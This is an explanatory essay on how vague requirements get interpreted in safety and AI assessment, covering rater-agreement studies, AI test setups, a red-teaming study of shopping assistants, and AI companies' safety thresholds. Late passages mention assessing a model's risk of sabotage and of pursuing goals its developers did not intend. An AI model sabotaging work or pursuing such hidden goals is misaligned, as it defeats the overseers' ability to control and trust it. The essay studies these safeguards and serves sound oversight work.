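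Discussing a requirement within each organisation doesn't help much when several organisations have to apply it. An AI developer, its customer and an outside assessor may each discuss a phrase at length and still interpret it differently, as New York's bias auditors did over which groups to compare.

People who benefit from one interpretation of a vague requirement also have a reason not to ask what it means. An employer that can avoid an audit by deciding that its software doesn't "substantially assist" hiring gains nothing by checking with the city. If a company can release a model on schedule only by reading "significant risk" narrowly, its staff may recognize the ambiguity and prefer not to resolve it.

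## Rating the risk and running the test: do assessors agree?

An engineer who misread a requirement, or chose not to ask what it meant, may not discover the problem until somebody assesses the finished system. The assessor has to decide whether the system complies, how dangerous its failures would be, how to run the tests and what the results show. Researchers have studied these judgements by giving several people the same material and comparing their answers.

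### Checking software against a privacy law

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Legal Implementation Readiness Decisions* (2011), Massey, Smith and colleagues gave 32 computer science graduate students 31 requirements for a medical records system. The students had to decide whether each requirement fully met the health privacy rules issued under HIPAA, an American law, or needed more work before anyone built it. They had 45 minutes, the text of one short section of the rules, and a list matching each requirement to the relevant paragraphs. All had studied software engineering, but none had done this kind of assessment before.

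An example from their training shows how easy it is to miss a problem. Under the rules, each user must have a unique name or number so that the system can track who did what. A requirement that lets users change their ID fails because two people could end up with the same one. Adding "so long as the user ID remains unique" doesn't solve this, because a user could take over an ID that a colleague had given up, and the access log would then show two people as one.

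The students agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08. Three experts, who were also authors of the study, reached 0.52 when they worked separately. (Both figures use a version of kappa for more than two raters.) All three had studied HIPAA compliance in software and one had a law degree, yet they disagreed on 12 of the 31 requirements. They then met for an hour and settled on an answer for each. The researchers compared these answers with the students' majority vote, and the rates they report work out as follows:

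| | Experts: complies | Experts: needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Students' majority: complies | 14 | 12 |
| Students' majority: needs work | 2 | 3 |

A company that followed the students' majority judgment would have implemented 12 of the 15 defective requirements. Most of the errors were approvals of defective requirements, possibly because an assessor who overlooks a problem approves the requirement by default.

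Some of the experts' disagreements ended as soon as one of them gave a reason. HIPAA requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding patient data. One software requirement was to log every new employee account. Two experts approved it. The third pointed out that the software should also log failed attempts to create an account, and the others accepted this.

The experts took longer to assess another requirement, under which the software would email a patient whenever somebody printed an emergency summary of her records. She could then check on the hospital, but nothing ensured that she would read it, so the experts debated whether the email counted as a mechanism for examining activity. They decided that the rule didn't cover notifications and approved the requirement because it broke no other rule, though a different panel might have rejected it.

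Massey and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively correct answer key exists, and the experts' answers are not a legal ruling. The experts had worked together before, so strangers might have agreed less. Practising engineers might do better than students with a five-minute tutorial. But the researchers deliberately chose a short, technical part of the law, and they expected students to do even worse on the less technical parts.

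If assessors can't agree on whether software complies, a company might at least ask them which parts of the law are unclear. Massey and colleagues tried this in their 2014 study, giving 17 students on a privacy course 50 minutes to mark every ambiguity in 104 lines of rules on electronic health records. The students had a guide to six types of ambiguity, including vagueness.

The students found an average of 33 ambiguities each, most often vagueness, but agreed only slightly on which paragraphs were free of ambiguity (a kappa of 0.04). One student marked 55 ambiguities in the first 11 paragraphs and none in the other 12. Students more interested in business or law found about four times as many words with several meanings as those more interested in building software. The software group found nearly twice as many places where the text left out necessary detail. A company that asks one reviewer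 to list the unclear sentences will therefore get a list that depends heavily on the reviewer.

The students also judged whether engineers should be able to build software that complied with each paragraph, but their agreement was no better than chance. In 104 of the 216 cases where a student thought engineers could do this, the same student had marked an unintended ambiguity in the paragraph. People evidently don't regard every ambiguity as an obstacle, so two reviewers who find the same unclear phrase may still disagree about whether to stop and ask a lawyer.

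### How a risk rating is built

Safety standards often require more testing for more dangerous failures, and assessors decide how dangerous each failure is by combining several scales. The car industry's standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, uses three. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the scales from its 2011 edition:

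| Class | Severity of the harm | Exposure: how often the situation arises | Controllability: who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% |
| 4 | | Almost every drive | |

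A table in the standard converts the three classes into a safety level from A to D, in effect by adding up their numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, which has the strictest requirements, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a car's emergency braking system might brake hard for no reason while another car is close behind. Two assessors agree that the crash could kill someone (severity 3) and that drivers have a car close behind them on almost every trip (exposure 4). Nobody has measured how many of the drivers behind would manage to avoid a collision, so the assessors have to estimate it. One thinks 92% would, which is controllability 2. The three ratings add up to 9, so the system needs level C. The other thinks 88% would, which is controllability 3, so the total is 10 and the system needs level D. For level D, the standard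 highly recommends deliberately introducing faults into the software to see how it responds, but for level C it only recommends this.

Because the classes add up, a one-step change on any of the three scales moves the result by one level, unless the total is too low to require a level. A manufacturer that wants a lower level could get one by lowering any of the three ratings by one step. Khastgir and colleagues say that the industry leans towards lower ratings because each higher level makes development more expensive.

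Hospitals often use a different method, failure mode and effects analysis, which the aerospace and car industries used first. A team lists everything that could go wrong in a process. It then usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard the failure would be to detect, and multiplies the scores to get a risk number between 1 and 1,000. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, show that adding one point to a score can raise this number by very different amounts. A failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 has a risk number of 192, as does one with scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point for severity raises the first number to 256 but the second only to 216.

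The scores also only give an order, which isn't enough to justify multiplying them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Two failures with the same risk number can therefore pose quite different dangers.

### Two hospital teams, one process

Shebl and her colleagues were the first to check whether two teams using this method would reach the same result, in a study published in 2009. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) gives the full account. She recruited two teams of seven from the same English hospital trust, each with at least one senior doctor, nurse and pharmacist. Both teams analysed how the hospitals used vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing, so staff have to monitor their levels in the blood. The teams had the same starting point, end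 point, scales and ground rules, and each met four times for 90 minutes.

They drew similar maps of the process, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest risk numbers | 12 and 168 | 32 and 576 |
| Total for the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failures with a risk number of 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

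Some hospitals act on every failure that scores above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 168, this hospital would have had three problems to fix by one team's analysis and 34 by the other's. With a cut-off of 200, it would have had none by the first team's analysis.

No failure appeared in both teams' top five, so the hospital's priorities would have depended on which list it used, which would not have happened if the second team had only been stricter. The first team gave a risk number of 12 to giving the drug to the wrong patient, the lowest on its list. The second team gave the same failure 168, as high as any number on the first team's list.

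The teams' membership may explain part of the difference. The first team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the second had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. The ten-point scales also left more room for disagreement than four- or five-point scales would. Leaving out the detection score, as some hospitals do, didn't make the teams' results agree.

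Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that the method used to combine team members' scores can also change which failures are ranked first. They suggest that members discuss their scores and agree on one, because the discussion brings out their reasons. This is sensible within a single team, but both of Shebl's teams scored by consensus and their scores still differed widely from each other.

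Agreement wouldn't have shown that the teams were right, either. Shebl, Franklin and Barber compared the analyses with 22 relevant incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Nine were of types the teams had not listed, and seven of those were missed doses. The teams also tended to give failures higher severity ratings than staff gave to similar incidents they reported. The teams may not have exaggerated, because they were predicting what could happen, while the staff were describing what had happened to one patient.

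A hospital could have two teams do every analysis and compare the results, but Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that one analysis takes about 96 hours of staff time. It would take less time to have a second team score a sample of the failures the first team listed, without seeing the first team's scores. The hospital would learn how much the ratings depend on who gives them, but it wouldn't discover failures that the first team had overlooked.

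### Giving the experts rules

More precise scales seem an obvious remedy. Khastgir and colleagues tested one with 12 car safety specialists from Europe and North America. The specialists rated a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. They considered two dangers, that the pod would drive into a pedestrian or cyclist and that it would brake when it shouldn't.

Three groups of four rated both dangers in four rounds. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds, though each group kept its moderator. Before the third round, they handed out rules that turned measurable quantities into classes. Severity, for example, depended on what the pod hit and how fast each was moving. The groups arrived at these safety levels ("none" means ordinary quality management):

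| | Round 1, no rules | Round 2, no rules | Round 3, with rules | Round 4, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | A, B, C | C, C, none | Three different levels | Up to two levels apart |
| Pod brakes unexpectedly | None, A, B | A, A, none | Three different levels | A, A, A |

In the third round, the people who had just rated the dangers without rules rated them again with rules, and no two groups agreed on either danger. In the fourth round, all three groups rated the braking danger level A, but partly by coincidence. Two groups put its severity at 1 and the third put it at 2. Level A requires the severity, exposure and controllability classes to total exactly 7, so the third group must have offset its higher severity with a lower class for exposure or controllability.

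The experts applied exact rules to a vaguely described situation. For a pod travelling faster than 16 km/h, the rules gave severity 2 if the pedestrian was moving at less than 2 km/h and severity 3 if she was walking at 5 km/h. The description of the danger, that the pod "travels into pedestrian / cyclist", did not include the pedestrian's speed. A group that imagined someone standing still and a group that imagined someone walking could both follow the rules and get different safety levels. Khastgir and colleagues confirm that the groups' ratings differed because they made different assumptions about the system and the collision.

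The researchers had also written no rules for rating exposure, because they were confident that everyone would choose class 4. But exposure ratings varied a great deal between groups. One group said that people from different countries understood severity and exposure differently.

Ratings of controllability varied more when participants used the rules than when they didn't. The standard defines this scale mainly by what drivers can do, and the pod has no driver. Parts of the rules were also hard to make sense of. For instance, when the pod was less than six metres and one second from an obstacle and could brake fairly hard, under the rules it counted as less controllable below 11 km/h than between 11 and 16 km/h. The researchers had told participants not to question whether the rules were valid.

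The study covered only three groups and two dangers, too few to show that rules make agreement worse. It also can't show that the rules caused the agreement in the last round, because the experts had already discussed the same dangers three times by then. It does show that a precise scale is not enough to make experts agree. Hanif and colleagues saw something similar when people classified difficult cases under the AI Act. They agreed with each other less when they used a decision tree than when they didn't.

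Exact rules produce agreement when all the assessors can see the evidence. In the password experiment by Hallett and colleagues, two researchers scored 138 programs against a fixed list and agreed almost perfectly. They could read the developers' solutions, while the car specialists had to imagine a crash. So before a company refines its risk scale, it should describe the situation assessors have to rate. For the pod, the description should include its speed, the pedestrian's speed, the distance between them and the state of the road.

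### One dataset, 29 analyses

Assessors with the same evidence may still analyse it differently. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. The records covered 2,053 players in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two people had independently rated the players' skin tone from photographs, and their ratings matched closely, so the teams didn't have to judge skin tone themselves.

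The 29 teams still had to decide which factors to adjust for. Some referees send off more players than others, defenders and strikers play differently, and leagues differ in both their players and their referees. The teams used 21 different combinations of adjustments. They commented on one another's methods and could revise their own before submitting a final answer.

Each team reported its answer as an odds ratio, where 1 means that skin tone made no difference. The middle estimate was 1.31, so the odds of being sent off were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

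Incompetence doesn't seem to explain the spread in results, because neither the teams' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods accounted for it. The teams' prior expectations didn't account for it either. The teams did not disagree completely, since none found a significant effect in the opposite direction. But a regulator who had hired one of them at random would have had about a one in three chance of being told that there was no significant evidence of bias.

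The same thing could easily happen with the X-ray reader. Suppose a hospital requires the system to "perform equally well for older patients". The system misreads 10% of images from old scanners and 4% from new ones, whatever the patient's age. But 80% of older patients go to a clinic with an old scanner, compared with 30% of younger patients. The error rate is then 8.8% for older patients and 5.8% for younger ones. An analyst who compares these figures will report a gap of three percentage points, while one who adjusts for the scanner will report no gap.

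Both calculations are correct. Older patients do get more wrong diagnoses, but the cause is the scanner used rather than their age. The hospital needs to know both facts, since it could fix the problem by replacing scanners or retraining the model. But if the requirement has to give a pass or fail, it must specify which comparison counts, preferably before anyone sees the results and knows which analysis would suit them.

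Silberzahn and colleagues posed an open research question, which left analysts more choices than a well-designed acceptance test would. Their result therefore suggests that assessors may disagree when a requirement names a goal and a dataset but no method of analysis. It doesn't show that they would disagree as much if the method were fixed.

### How the setup changes an AI test

Testing general-purpose AI models involves further choices, because a model's score depends on the software around it and on the people testing it. Suppose a model scores 95% on a reasoning test when testers adapt the setup to it, and 70% with the standard setup. If its developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, it would have to add them only if testers used the adapted setup.

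Which result should count depends on the purpose of the test. The standard setup is usually better for choosing between models, because it tests them all under the same conditions. But the adapted setup matters more when the question is whether a model could help a criminal, since a determined criminal would also look for the software that gets the most out of the model.

The tester's methods also matter when people search for failures by hand. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to get harmful or otherwise faulty answers from AI shopping assistants. Each person worked both with and without help from other AI systems, which suggested what to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted the report. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded without this help and 14.2% with it. If a retailer allowed at most 10% of attacks to succeed, the assistants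 would pass when people tested them without help but fail when the same people had it.

The AI's help also had drawbacks. It led people to try a wider range of attacks overall, but a suggestion could narrow what they tried next. They often accepted the AI's judgement that an answer was harmful and made few changes to its draft of the report. When two assessors accept the same AI's verdict, their agreement doesn't show whether they would have reached that verdict themselves.

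Park and colleagues also asked four practitioners who work on responsible AI what they would need from such a test. Besides a list of failures, they wanted to know which kinds of attack the testers had tried, how the testers had produced each finding, and whether a successful attack still worked after the developers tried to fix the problem. They also wanted someone to evaluate the AI systems that had helped with the testing.

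A requirement that depends on an AI test therefore has to specify more than a test and a passing score. Two testers can be expected to reach the same verdict only if it also fixes these settings:

1. Model version: which version the testers use, and whether it has the same safeguards as the one customers will get. A result for last month's model may not hold after an update.
2. Prompts: the exact instructions the model receives or, if testers write their own, what they must cover and whether an AI may suggest attacks.
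3. Tools: whether the model can search the web, run code or keep notes, and what other software surrounds it.
4. Number of attempts: how many tries the model gets at each task, and whether one success is enough. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20.
5. Effort spent drawing out ability: how skilled the testers must be, how long they must work, and whether they should adapt the setup to the model. Evaluators call this elicitation. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task or that nobody tried very hard to make it succeed.
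6. Grading: who or what decides whether an answer counts as a success, by what criteria, and how to resolve disagreements. If an AI does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions without seeing them first.

Effort is the hardest of these to specify. A company can require 20 attempts or a particular set of tools, but "a skilled tester" is vague, and one team may find much more in 100 hours than another. A setup that is too rigid may also become outdated quickly, because users may discover a better way to run the model the week after the test. A company could require one run with a standard setup, so that it can compare results over time, and another in which testers get the highest score they can within a stated budget. It would still have to decide in advance which score triggers the safeguards.

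## When the obstacle is the organisation and not the wording

A company can specify every detail of a test and still release a system that fails it. Some researchers therefore think that vague wording is a minor problem. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Engineers often know what a requirement demands, or notice a danger without one.
2. Dealing with it costs money or delays a release.
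3. The people who control budgets and schedules advance their careers by releasing products.
4. They therefore refuse, and would still refuse if the requirement were clearer.

The evidence for the first three steps is fairly good. The fourth is much less certain.

### Engineers who already had a solution

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. The researchers supplied no principles or checklist, so the participants had noticed these problems themselves.

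One interviewee had to write software that rounded the coordinates of properties when checking whether they were eligible for insurance. He realised that the rounding would wrongly exclude some people and suggested a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he quit.

Another engineer's manager wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed switching off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the idea as too much work. Neither of them would have learned anything new from a clearer privacy policy.

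Some engineers did get their way. One reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, and his company investigated at once because several recent crane accidents had been widely reported. Another refused to take part in a rushed update of hospital software, and management reconsidered. A third wanted to stop a plan to identify people from photographs. He argued that the team was too small for such a difficult project, and his managers dropped it without his having to win an argument about surveillance.

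Whether engineers felt able to refuse depended partly on their savings, their families and their immigration status. In the United States, someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has to find another quickly or leave the country. Two engineers could therefore interpret a requirement the same way but act differently because being fired would harm one of them much more than the other.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns, so their study can't show how common these experiences are. Regret about past work does seem common. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. But the cases in Widder and colleagues' study mostly concern dangers that engineers had spotted, not written requirements that managers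 had ignored. These cases support the first three steps of the argument but don't test the fourth.

### Launch dates, targets and reorganisations

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees said their colleagues were usually friendly unless a recommendation might delay a launch. Product teams also tended to consult them only after training a model, when changes were expensive.

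Companies judged teams by targets such as revenue or monthly users, and people could rarely prove that ethics work improved these numbers. One intern had to look for evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature of its platform alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they depended on relationships to persuade people, and each reorganisation could break up those relationships.

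Persuasion can be risky for the person doing it. One interviewee left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. The best-known case is that of Timnit Gebru. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Google fired her while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental and bias effects of large language models. (Google said that she had resigned.)

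Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them were volunteering time on responsible AI outside their official roles, and some of these volunteers struggled to get credit for it in performance reviews. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from bad press, so practitioners would ask in meetings what would happen if journalists found out. At a workshop on the early findings, several groups recommended letting employees, oversight committees and board members veto an AI system without being overruled by others in the company.

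Lack of time can also make an evaluation worse without stopping it. Deng and colleagues describe studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) in which practitioners said that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to surface-level checks for bias. For example, a team with two weeks to test an X-ray reader could check its accuracy for older women separately and find out whether the errors came from one make of scanner. If the team had only two days, it might only compare accuracy for men and women, but it could still truthfully report that it had tested for bias.

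Most of this evidence comes from people who do ethics work, and managers might describe the same events differently. Some recommendations may have been poor, or may have addressed dangers too remote to justify a delay. Ali and colleagues interviewed one director outside the field, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that such problems rarely arose because the company was well managed, though academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at work. Some managers may therefore never have received a request from such a team, let alone refused one.

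### Why the wording still matters

The fourth step assumes that a manager's incentives stay the same when a requirement becomes clearer. But some ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that unclear law was one reason they couldn't get support. Engineers who received a fairness toolkit would ask what score they had to reach ("80%? 85%?"), and often nobody could tell them. Interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take the work more seriously, especially if it carried fines. Some also wanted regulation to set a standard they could work towards.

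Vague wording and bad incentives can make each other worse. Suppose a policy requires the X-ray reader to be "robust". The team could blur some images it already has, which takes a week, or collect images from a new make of scanner, which takes three months. A manager who wants to launch on time can choose the blurred images without breaking any rule, and an engineer who objects can only say that she reads "robust" differently. If the policy requires images from a new make of scanner, the manager can still choose the blurred ones, but he has to get the policy changed or break it, and he can't claim that he is just interpreting it differently.

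The password experiments also count against the fourth step, because more freelancers protected users' passwords when the job description asked them to. But their client wanted secure storage, and nobody was pressing them to leave it out. Clear wording may be enough when people have merely overlooked something, but somebody also has to enforce a requirement that people have a reason to resist.

### How a vague duty turns into paperwork

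A company can satisfy a vague law without openly resisting it. Symbolic compliance means adopting the documents, roles and reviews that a rule calls for without changing what the company builds or releases. Lauren Edelman studied how this happened with American law against discrimination at work, and Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues summarise their research, which describes a process with three main steps:

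1. Lawmakers impose a vague duty. They might forbid employers to discriminate, for example, without saying what an employer must do to prevent it.
2. Companies invent procedures to show that they take the duty seriously. A human resources department might write a policy, train managers and set up a complaints office.
3. Courts treat the procedures as evidence that the company took proper care, even if it hires and promotes people as it did before.

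Other companies then have a good reason to copy the procedures and less reason to do anything more. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The staff who run the complaints office may believe in it, and a judge who has no definition of adequate prevention can more easily check whether the office exists than whether it works.

The same thing could happen with AI. A supplier whose system must be "robust" could appoint a robustness committee and design a form for it to complete. If regulators accepted the completed form as proof of robustness, the supplier would in effect have written its own requirement. Deng and colleagues suggest that this may already be happening in responsible AI work, but the studies they reviewed mostly report practitioners' fears of box-ticking, not measurements of it.

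Procedures that a company invents for itself can be useful. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. They mostly thought this helped. To tell whether such a committee is symbolic, an outsider could ask which projects it has changed or stopped, and what happened when a product team disagreed with it.

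More precise wording doesn't rule out symbolic compliance, as Ontario's surgical checklists suggest. But precision makes it harder for a company to choose the interpretation that is cheapest to follow and have others accept it as the law.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan came to a more favourable view of vague law when they studied corporate privacy. According to Rakova and colleagues, they found that broad legislation made companies rely on the judgement of their own privacy professionals, who gained autonomy and power. A detailed list of requirements might have reduced these professionals' job to ticking off items.

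This is compatible with Edelman's account. When nobody is sure what a law requires, whoever interprets it for the company becomes important, and that person may be a privacy expert with access to the board or a junior employee who can't delay a launch. Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that companies need both outside pressure and internal measures, such as putting privacy on the board's agenda. Vague wording is therefore less dangerous when the interpreter can say no and the company fears what a regulator might do.

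### Interpretation as the work itself

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, question whether a principle contains a finished instruction that people can then fail to carry out. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, including police, researchers, and people from companies and organisations that support survivors. They chose a field where people broadly share a moral purpose, so that commercial pressure couldn't easily explain all the differences between them.

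Participants still understood "privacy" in very different ways. One worked on a chatbot that advises people who may be victims of exploitation. Because an abuser might be watching the screen, the chatbot has no user accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. An investigator took privacy to mean protecting data already held, and was otherwise willing to combine any sources that might expose exploitation. Both had considered privacy, but the chatbot's designers worried about endangering victims, while the investigator worried about failing to find them.

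On this view, people work out what a principle means when they encounter particular data, users and dangers, so nobody can write out the judgement in advance. Even with a more detailed rule, someone still has to make that judgement. Another team in the study was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation, and had to decide whether to store the workers' photographs. Frontline staff wanted the photographs to tell apart workers with similar names, but the developers decided that storing them put workers at too much risk. A rule to "collect only necessary data" wouldn't have settled this, because the two groups disagreed about what was necessary. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that a checklist or procedural guideline alone may be too rigid.

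They are probably right about requirements for a team to discover what could go wrong, particularly with a new kind of system or when the people affected have conflicting interests. "Consider who could be harmed" should stay open-ended, because a fixed list would omit whatever its author hadn't thought of. The argument is weaker for requirements used to reach a verdict. A hospital can't compare two X-ray readers using reports in which each supplier has defined "robust" in its own way.

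People can also write down the result of a judgement they couldn't have specified in advance. Deciding that the chatbot should reset after two hours took an understanding of abusive relationships, but any tester can check whether it does. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend documenting the reasoning behind such decisions, including the alternatives a team rejected. This matters most when the team decided not to collect something, since a reviewer who sees only the finished tool won't know that anyone considered collecting photographs.

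People with good judgement still need time and authority. One participant was developing a tool to detect forced labour at sea and believed that doing it responsibly meant spending a long time with its future users. The fellowship that funded the work provided neither the resources nor the mandate for this, and the prototype was never finished. The study relies on 14 people's accounts of their own work and included no survivors, so it can't show whose interpretation served survivors best.

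### Finding the cause of a failure

When a team fails to meet a requirement, a company can start by asking two qualified people outside the team what the requirement means in that case. Both should have enough time to consider the question and no stake in the release date.

| Cause | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The two outsiders give different answers, and each can defend theirs | Someone with authority chooses a reading and writes it down, with a worked example |
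| Skill | The outsiders agree, but the team used an unsuitable method or can't explain its choice | Train the team or have an expert work with it |
| Authority | The team knew what to do, but lacked the time or somebody overruled it | Put the work in the schedule and budget, let someone outside the product team stop a release, and protect people who report problems |

Several causes may be present at once. A shallow evaluation could come from a lack of skill or time, and the company can find out which by giving the same team two more weeks. If the second evaluation is no better, the team probably needs help more than time.

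A company should also look at several past decisions together. If a vague requirement has come up ten times and the team has chosen the least demanding interpretation every time, the wording has probably served as an excuse. Rewriting the requirement would remove the excuse but not change the deadline. The company would also have to allow time for the more demanding work and give someone the power to insist on it.

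## How AI companies have applied their own safety thresholds

Some AI companies have committed in writing to delay or restrict a model that becomes too dangerous, and have named the people who decide when that happens. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. These frontier safety frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

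The evidence on how AI companies have applied their safety thresholds comes from company documents and public disputes, not studies of engineers at work. These sources show what a company announced and which words its critics contested, but not how staff argued over those words before a release or how often they applied a threshold without difficulty.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

The frameworks consist mainly of if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the process has four steps:

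1. Threshold: OpenAI describes a capability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has two levels, High and Critical.
2. Evaluation: staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker would try to get around refusals.
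3. Finding: an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper study. The test scores inform this decision but don't settle it.
4. Safeguards: a model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. The group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendation.

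The thresholds themselves contain vague words (italicised here). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has one threshold for AI systems that can "*significantly* help individuals or groups with *basic* technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model can reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against *reasonably hardened* targets", meaning targets with reasonably good defences.

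Anthropic and OpenAI have both made parts of their thresholds less vague. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so assessors share a baseline. But they still have to decide whether the help is "meaningful". Suppose a trial found that 10% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task without a model and 15% could with one. Two assessors could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

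### Anthropic's first year

Anthropic's early trouble was over which tests its policy required. When the company replaced the first version of the policy in October 2024, it listed several ways it had not met that version's exact terms. The list is in its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

The first version of Anthropic's policy named some placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. They represented tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic switched to other tasks, which it considered a stronger test, without amending the policy. The policy allowed this if it fixed only the length of the tasks and the placeholders were examples, but required an amendment first if the tasks were themselves part of the policy. Anthropic acknowledged that its wording could support the stricter reading and said that the new version resolved the ambiguity.

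The new tasks may well have been better. It still matters which interpretation is right, because a company that can replace a test without formal approval could also replace it with an easier one.

Exact numbers also caused problems. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it then extended the interval to six months. The policy had also called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model grew sixfold in scale. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish this sixfold margin because its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence.

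### Safeguards as a precaution

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and model theft. Under a later version, the company could keep a model at ASL-2 only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

That phrase is vague, but it put the burden of proof on the company. If staff couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, they could hardly claim that it was far away. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models, including software that screens questions and answers for dangerous biological content. Anthropic says it has applied the safeguards as a precaution when a model approached a threshold and staff were unsure whether it had crossed.

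A precautionary rule lets a company act before it has settled whether a model crosses a threshold. But the rule is only as strong as the safeguards it triggers, and a company can reword those too. In the same month, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to a footnote on what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders.

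The AI R&D-4 threshold was harder to apply. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. But it also wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

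Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Comparing a model with its predecessor is much easier than deciding whether it could replace a junior researcher, so the promise made the disputed judgement less important. Outsiders got an analysis of roughly the danger the threshold was meant to address, whether or not they agreed with Anthropic's finding.

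### The "zone of ambiguity"

Two weeks later, when Anthropic released version 3.0, it wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't establish whether they had passed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly. If they had failed, Anthropic could have argued that they were too weak to help a would-be attacker. Passing removes that argument but doesn't show that the models are dangerous, because answering questions about a virus is very different from growing one.

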